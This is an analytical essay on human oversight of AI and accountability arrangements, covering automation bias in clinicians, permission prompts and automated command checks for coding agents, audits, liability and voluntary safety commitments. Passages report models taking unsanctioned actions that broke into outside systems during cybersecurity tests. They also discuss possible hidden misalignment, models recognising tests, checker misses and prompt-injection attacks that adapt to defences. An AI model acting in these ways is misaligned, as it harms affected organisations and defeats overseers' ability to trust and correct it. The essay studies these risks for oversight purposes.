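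That is good news for anyone who wants to help doctors. But the published counts also show how the doctors did as reviewers of the assistant, which was right in 87.5% of cases by itself:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Assistant wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The doctors avoided 31 of the assistant's 92 errors (34%), but they ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%). Because the assistant was right seven times as often as it was wrong, the first rate had to be seven times the second for the doctors to break even, and it was only about three times. They made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 if they had accepted every answer unread.

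### Wrong advice and the people who accept it

When the doctors in that experiment had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the assistant's sources supported its advice. If they thought at least one source did, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. Still, a citation that helps a doctor accept good advice plausibly also makes bad advice more convincing.

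Training doesn't stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, serious errors for the other. About 70% of the doctors consulted them, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

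In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate, so a hospital that counted only switches would miss this effect.

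Several changes to the design of such systems might help, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An override that takes one click should therefore lead to more corrections than one that requires a written justification, although a hospital may want the justification for its records.

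Explanations have been disappointing as an aid to overseers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors agree with a diagnosis more often, even though some explanations contained errors.

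**Warnings from other AI systems.** The best evidence that any change helps people catch AI errors comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained to use AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had put serious errors into its recommendations for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models by different developers. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

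The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. Researchers also planted the errors, and three other models may spot a planted error more easily than one that language models tend to make, because all three could make the same mistake. Even so, directing a doctor's attention to the doubtful cases seems more promising than asking her to be equally suspicious of everything.

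### Discrimination that no single case reveals

A reviewer looking at one rejected job application can rarely tell whether the AI discriminated, because the rejection may be reasonable for that applicant. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would filter out biased advice. About 1,400 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one.

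The overseers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced bias against one gender in the final decisions, but not bias over nationality. Changing the system therefore reduced some of the bias that human review did not. In the Commission's own account of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

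This is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to catch discrimination, since the participants were professionals and numerous. It has little bearing on audits of thousands of decisions together, where such a pattern would show. An employer that wants human oversight to prevent discrimination should pay for such an audit before paying another person to approve each rejection.

### What a weaker judge can add

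Overseers increasingly have to judge systems that outperform them at the task. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

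Suppose one of those physicians had to approve each of the system's diagnoses in the difficult cases. If she replaced some of them at random with her own, the chance that each of those diagnoses was right would fall from 83% to 36%. She would improve the results only by overruling the system when it was less likely to be right than she was, and the study did not test whether physicians can recognise those cases.

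Two trials of doctors using AI give little reason for confidence that human overseers catch its errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when doctors could use GPT-4, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, was more encouraging because doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But doctors and AI together were still not reliably better than the AI alone.

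The comparison in Microsoft's study is harsh on doctors in some ways. Each worked alone, without the specialists a hospital would consult on such a case. The score also measures how often they found the diagnosis, and checking a diagnosis can be much easier than finding it. A physician who would not have thought of a rare infection can still order the blood test that rules it out.

Simulated cases also leave out work that doctors do before anyone writes a case down. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older multiple-choice tests for this, telling Reuters that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). His system had to ask for its information, a real advance on those tests, but the answers it received still came from a written case, whereas a doctor at the bedside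 can notice that a patient who says she feels fine is struggling to breathe.

Microsoft's next study, with a Boston hospital, will have real patients use the system and compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. That should show whether the system's advantage holds outside a simulation, but the study would need a third group to show whether physician supervision makes the system safer.

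Even if the system proves better at diagnosis in hospitals, a doctor may have other reasons to intervene. An 85-year-old may prefer not to have a lung biopsy however likely cancer is, and the system shouldn't make that decision for him just because it has a higher diagnostic score. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the system off. Some failures are obvious without much expertise, such as a report that describes a prostate in a woman because the software opened the wrong file.

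A hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients would do better to have the doctor check that the file belongs to the patient, ask what the patient wants, and send cases that don't fit what she sees to a specialist. None of these jobs requires her to diagnose every case again. If the hospital tells her to approve or reject each diagnosis instead, she will spend most of her time on the part of the work where she is weakest.

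### Agents that ask for permission

Software agents pose a different difficulty because they can act faster than anyone can read. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before running a command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

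An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a test environment, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI system assesses each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

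These results may overstate how often real users approve dangerous commands, because Anthropic published them to support a change to its product and people protect a test environment less carefully than their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Even if real users caught three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

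Having a person review the commands that the automated check let through would have added very little. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands (f in the formula). A fairly high f would be tolerable here because the agent can usually find another route after a wrongful block, whereas a harmful command that the check misses might delete a company's data. Doctors who dismiss a correct flag can't count on their mistake doing so little harm.

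Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm.

In a quarter of interactive sessions, users had already switched off permission checks at the start instead of approving commands one at a time. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, which may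 be a sensible use of their attention.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submitted before starting work. Some had probably just changed their minds about what they wanted. But a plan is also easier to judge than a single command in the middle of a long task, which is hard to assess without knowing what came before it. Human review of fast agents is therefore likely to be most useful for the plan, the few actions that software holds back because they can't be undone, and the finished work.

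The automated check needs oversight too. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that asking for constant approval doesn't work but notes that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three of its models with the check switched on. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers do much better when they adapt to a particular defence.

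A developer can test a checking system by planting known errors and counting how many it catches, along with how many safe actions it blocks. The checker should ideally come from a different family of models than the system it checks. People can review a sample of its decisions and every change to its rules, which is a manageable amount of reading. Adding a third system to check the second only creates another system that needs checking, unless someone remains responsible for deciding how many missed errors are acceptable.

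### Rules that protect the system and blame the person

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and made two objections. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The second is that, because the policies assume people can, requiring human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. For example, an agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate fraud detector by saying that a caseworker always makes the final decision, instead of fixing the detector.

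Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had left them little practice, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

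The Claude Code experiment shows how this could happen with AI agents. If a user approves a destructive command after 50 harmless ones, the log will record her approval, and the company that designed the requests can cite it. Yet about 95% of the testers in that position approved the command too.

One reply to Elish is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias. But this supports holding people responsible for errors only when they had the time, information and power to prevent them. If a hospital gives a doctor four hours of work to do in one hour, the hospital should answer for what she misses.

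Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and operators who took over when their autonomous car got into danger. The same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Success in one job is weak evidence of success in another, so human oversight needs to be tested separately for each use.

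Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could adopt the system. Walter (2023) also recommends relying on human overseers only in cases where someone has proved that they prevent harm. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias partly meets these recommendations.

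A hospital could test the triage tool on past X-rays in three arms: doctors alone, the tool alone, and doctors reviewing the tool's results. If the doctors reviewing the tool's results missed at least as many patients as the tool alone, the hospital could not cite their review as an argument that the tool was safe. It might still adopt the tool if the tool was good enough by itself, and assign the doctors to more useful work.

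The proposal's drawback is that a strict demand for proof could keep out a system that does better than the overworked staff it would assist. It also can't be applied in the same way to everything overseers do. A trial of a few thousand X-rays won't show how staff respond to a fault that occurs once in ten years. To test that, the hospital has to rehearse the fault, as airlines do with engine failures, and see whether the person on duty can find the stop button and knows she is allowed to press it.

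## Accountability: outside assessment, liability and penalties

A hospital has little reason to check whether its doctors catch the triage tool's errors unless someone can ask for the results and act on them. The same is true of a provider's accuracy tests and a developer's safety framework.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For any arrangement, we can therefore ask who answers to whom, on what evidence and with what consequence.

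This is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than "responsible". A provider that publishes a long safety report but takes no questions is being transparent. If it takes questions from a patients' group that cannot act on the answers, it is consulting people. It is accountable only if it can face consequences for a bad answer, though these may be a lost contract or public embarrassment rather than a fine.

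### Four kinds of assessment

| Form | Who judges | What can follow from a bad result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company's own staff | Managers can change or delay the product | The auditors' careers depend on the company |
| Paid outside audit | A firm or non-profit that the company chooses | Often only a critical report | The company can choose a more lenient auditor next time |
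| Government testing | A public body | Depends on its legal powers | It may rely on the company for access |
| Certification | An accredited body working to a published standard | No certificate, which can mean no sales | It covers only what the standard covers |

Internal auditors know where to look for problems, but readers can rarely compare their findings with an outside review. Readers could do so with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low. Anthropic published the report with one review by two of their colleagues and another by METR.

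Preparing evidence for an outsider can uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting files for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

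Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to supervise auditors and banning them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The United States has no comparable rules for AI evaluators.

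Government testers don't need fees from the companies whose models they test, but they can also make mistakes. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. As a public body, the institute answers to ministers, whom MPs can question about that choice, while a private evaluator that made the same mistake might answer only to its client.

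Requiring certification can keep a product off the market, but buyers may overestimate what the certifier checked. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body, as EU law calls such certifiers, had no general duty to inspect the implants or make unannounced visits, though it had to act on evidence of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

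### What the AI Act leaves to the provider

For most high-risk uses in Annex III, the AI Act doesn't require assessment by a notified body. The provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation, confirms that it designed the system as documented, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. It may also decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, if it documents its reasons.

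In Bovens's terms, there is no forum until an authority asks for the file, which may be after somebody has been harmed.

The triage tool's provider faces an outside check because the tool is a medical device. The provider chooses and pays the notified body that does the check, but it can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal. Those rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor.

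### Building and challenging an assurance case

The provider could give the notified body an assurance case. Its main claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for sorting adult chest X-rays in a hospital with a doctor on duty all night. The provider would support this with smaller claims, and the notified body would look for gaps.

| Supporting claim | Provider's evidence | Assessor's challenge | Evidence that would answer it |
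|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 90% of urgent X-rays | A test on images from three outside hospitals | All three use the same make of scanner | A test on every make named in the instructions |
| A doctor opens the missed X-rays in time | The four-hour timer worked throughout a trial | The trial had two doctors on duty, but most hospitals have one | A trial with one doctor |
| Updates don't make the tool worse | Each new version passes the same accuracy test | Developers may have tuned the tool to those images | New images that the developers haven't seen |

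The staffing challenge is the most damaging of these, because the timer doesn't help if nobody is free to open the X-ray. The provider could run the new trial, or narrow its main claim to hospitals with two doctors at night.

Confidence in the whole argument can also be much lower than confidence in its parts. If the argument depends on five independent claims all being true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the assessor can be only about 77% sure of all five.

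An assurance case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the engineers who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An assessor should therefore look for reasons the main claim might be false, not just check that every claim has a document attached.

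### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument like this about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

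The claim about unknown misalignment rests on four supporting claims, two of which are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each of the four cut the odds of misalignment to a third, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if all four relied on the same tests, and a model could recognise those tests, the reduction might be closer to a factor of three.

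METR published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

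That last criticism is the most serious. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods would give a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" result should then reduce that 20% only to about 14%. The result would be reassuring only if the methods gave it much less often when the risk was high.

In October, the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic controlled how much evidence its reviewers saw, and it had provided more for an earlier review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, when METR (2026) also saw a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen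 questions.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the October review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers who hope to be invited back may soften their criticism in advance. The phrase "far from adequate" suggests that this didn't happen here.

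On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR researchers, including company laptops and office space. The access comes without a veto. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

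Payment is a smaller problem in this case. METR said in 2025 that it had taken no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though they had given it free model access and computing credits. The personal ties are harder to avoid because few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked together. A second team from outside that circle would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy.

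Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those regulators can issue binding orders, while METR can only publish. Publishing does have some effect. After METR (2026) listed its disagreements with the February version of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic produced a revised version for a second review. METR had also found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in May it updated its review of that report.

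Anthropic has had to explain itself to METR, which has questioned and judged it. This has led to criticism and some rewriting. Like many audit offices, METR has no power to punish, but an audit office reports to a parliament that does, while nobody with such power has to act on METR's findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, may request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

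Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider can confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. An accountant can check a balance sheet against agreed rules, but METR had to decide for itself what counted as adequate evidence. That makes its judgement less certain, but it doesn't seem a reason to delay outside assessment, since METR's objections show which claims need better tests.

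### Who pays for harm

A court can order a company to compensate someone. If the triage tool misses a collapsed lung, the patient might sue the tool's provider or the hospital. She might also sue the company whose general-purpose model writes the explanations, but only if a false explanation contributed to the delay in treatment.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The directive expressly covers software, including AI, and makers of defective components can also be liable. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A hospital that only uses an AI tool is not a manufacturer, but it could become liable as one if it substantially modifies the tool.

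The patient must still prove that the tool was defective and that the defect harmed her, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the provider doesn't comply. It also presumes one if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

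A single missed X-ray doesn't prove a defect, because a declared sensitivity of 95% allows for some misses. Suppose an update reduced the tool's sensitivity to 90%. Out of 200 urgent X-rays, it would now miss 20 instead of 10. Each missed patient could show that the tool had become worse, but there would be only a 50% chance that the old version would have flagged her X-ray. A court that required proof that the defect more likely than not caused the miss would reject all 20 claims. If sensitivity fell to 89%, the tool would miss 22, the chance would rise to 55%, and all 22 patients could win, including the 10 whom the old version would have missed anyway.

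The provider could often settle the question by running the patient's X-ray through the earlier version. A court should be suspicious of a provider that deleted that version after learning of the harm.

Claims against the hospital usually depend on fault, which is harder to prove. A doctor who accepts a result from a usually reliable tool doesn't look careless, and neither does a hospital that followed the instructions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure in such cases and sometimes presume a causal link between a breach of duty and what the AI did. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Fault claims therefore remain under 27 sets of national rules, as do discrimination claims, which the product directive doesn't cover.

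In the United States, courts are applying older law to AI. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbot characters. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his mother's product liability claims over the app's design to proceed, along with a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

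*Mobley v. Workday* could affect how courts divide liability between providers and deployers. A job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. If the agency reasoning is upheld, a provider of biased software can be liable along with its customers.

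Deployers can't pass liability to the software. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a customer about a fare. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Most people won't go to court over a small sum. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, but it doesn't entitle them to compensation. A complaint procedure helps only people who know that software affected them and can get someone to reconsider the decision. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after software had selected them for checks. Many spent years trying to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and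 offered each victim at least €30,000.

Employees may know about a problem long before any victim does, but they can lose money by speaking up. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a hidden test result might not be protected. The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive is less useful when conduct is dangerous but legal. For example, a researcher who thinks a risk report is badly argued may have no breach to report.

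### Fines and the FTC's investigation

| Rule | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| California, SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
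| White House Accord | Nobody | None |

The higher of the two EU figures normally applies. For a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a single violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. These companies may care more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the penalty.

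Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, propose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Unlike METR, it meets all of Bovens's conditions. But it needs enough skilled staff to use those powers, and it recruits from the same small group of experts as the companies.

The United States has no comparable federal AI law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs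 testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can sometimes act on broken voluntary promises, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers, though a company can reduce this risk by promising less. A first case usually results in an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry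 accord*).

The accord had no dates until December. Each company is now due to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "aims" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

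The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could truthfully report that a company met all of them even if they were weak. The company hires the auditor, and the published deadlines include no penalty for a bad result. Still, the accord gives the board committee a defined task, and directors can replace a chief executive. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

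The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even looser. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

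### Voluntary promises or enforceable duties

Voluntary commitments can take effect much faster than laws. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic about a month after the company promised to admit them, whereas the EU's high-risk duties will start more than three years after the AI Act became law. Companies can also try methods before anyone knows which work, and lawmakers can later require the good ones, as California did with safety frameworks. If Cotra is right that the science is immature, a law requiring particular tests today could force companies to keep using bad ones.

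Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he lists costly steps Anthropic has taken, such as strict biological safeguards.

A company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. The campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that risks were under control. In reply, Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. An expert panel cited by Forkast found that industry leaders had weakened or voided earlier commitments to pause as they approached dangerous thresholds.

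A commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise the commitment. It is reasonable to want flexibility when nobody knows what the next model will do, but the Commons business committee's objection in November to relying on voluntary cooperation applies here too.

In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues for enforceable standards. He points out that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them and hired away their staff. He wants the companies to fund evaluators through an independent grant-making body. He also wants Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could certify evaluators, set rules and enforce them.

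American stockbrokers have regulated themselves for decades under the supervision of a federal regulator. The same system could work for AI, but the companies would know far more than the government about what they were regulating, so they might write rules that suited themselves. Independent funding would help only if the companies couldn't cut it after a bad review, so a compulsory levy would be safer than donations.

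The case for enforceable duties is stronger, as long as the law defines the relationship between company and assessor and leaves the choice of tests open. It could require a developer to accept an assessor it did not choose, let the assessor publish its findings, and answer each objection by a deadline. A regulator could act if an answer was inadequate. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to tell a regulator how it would fix a report that METR had called "far from adequate".
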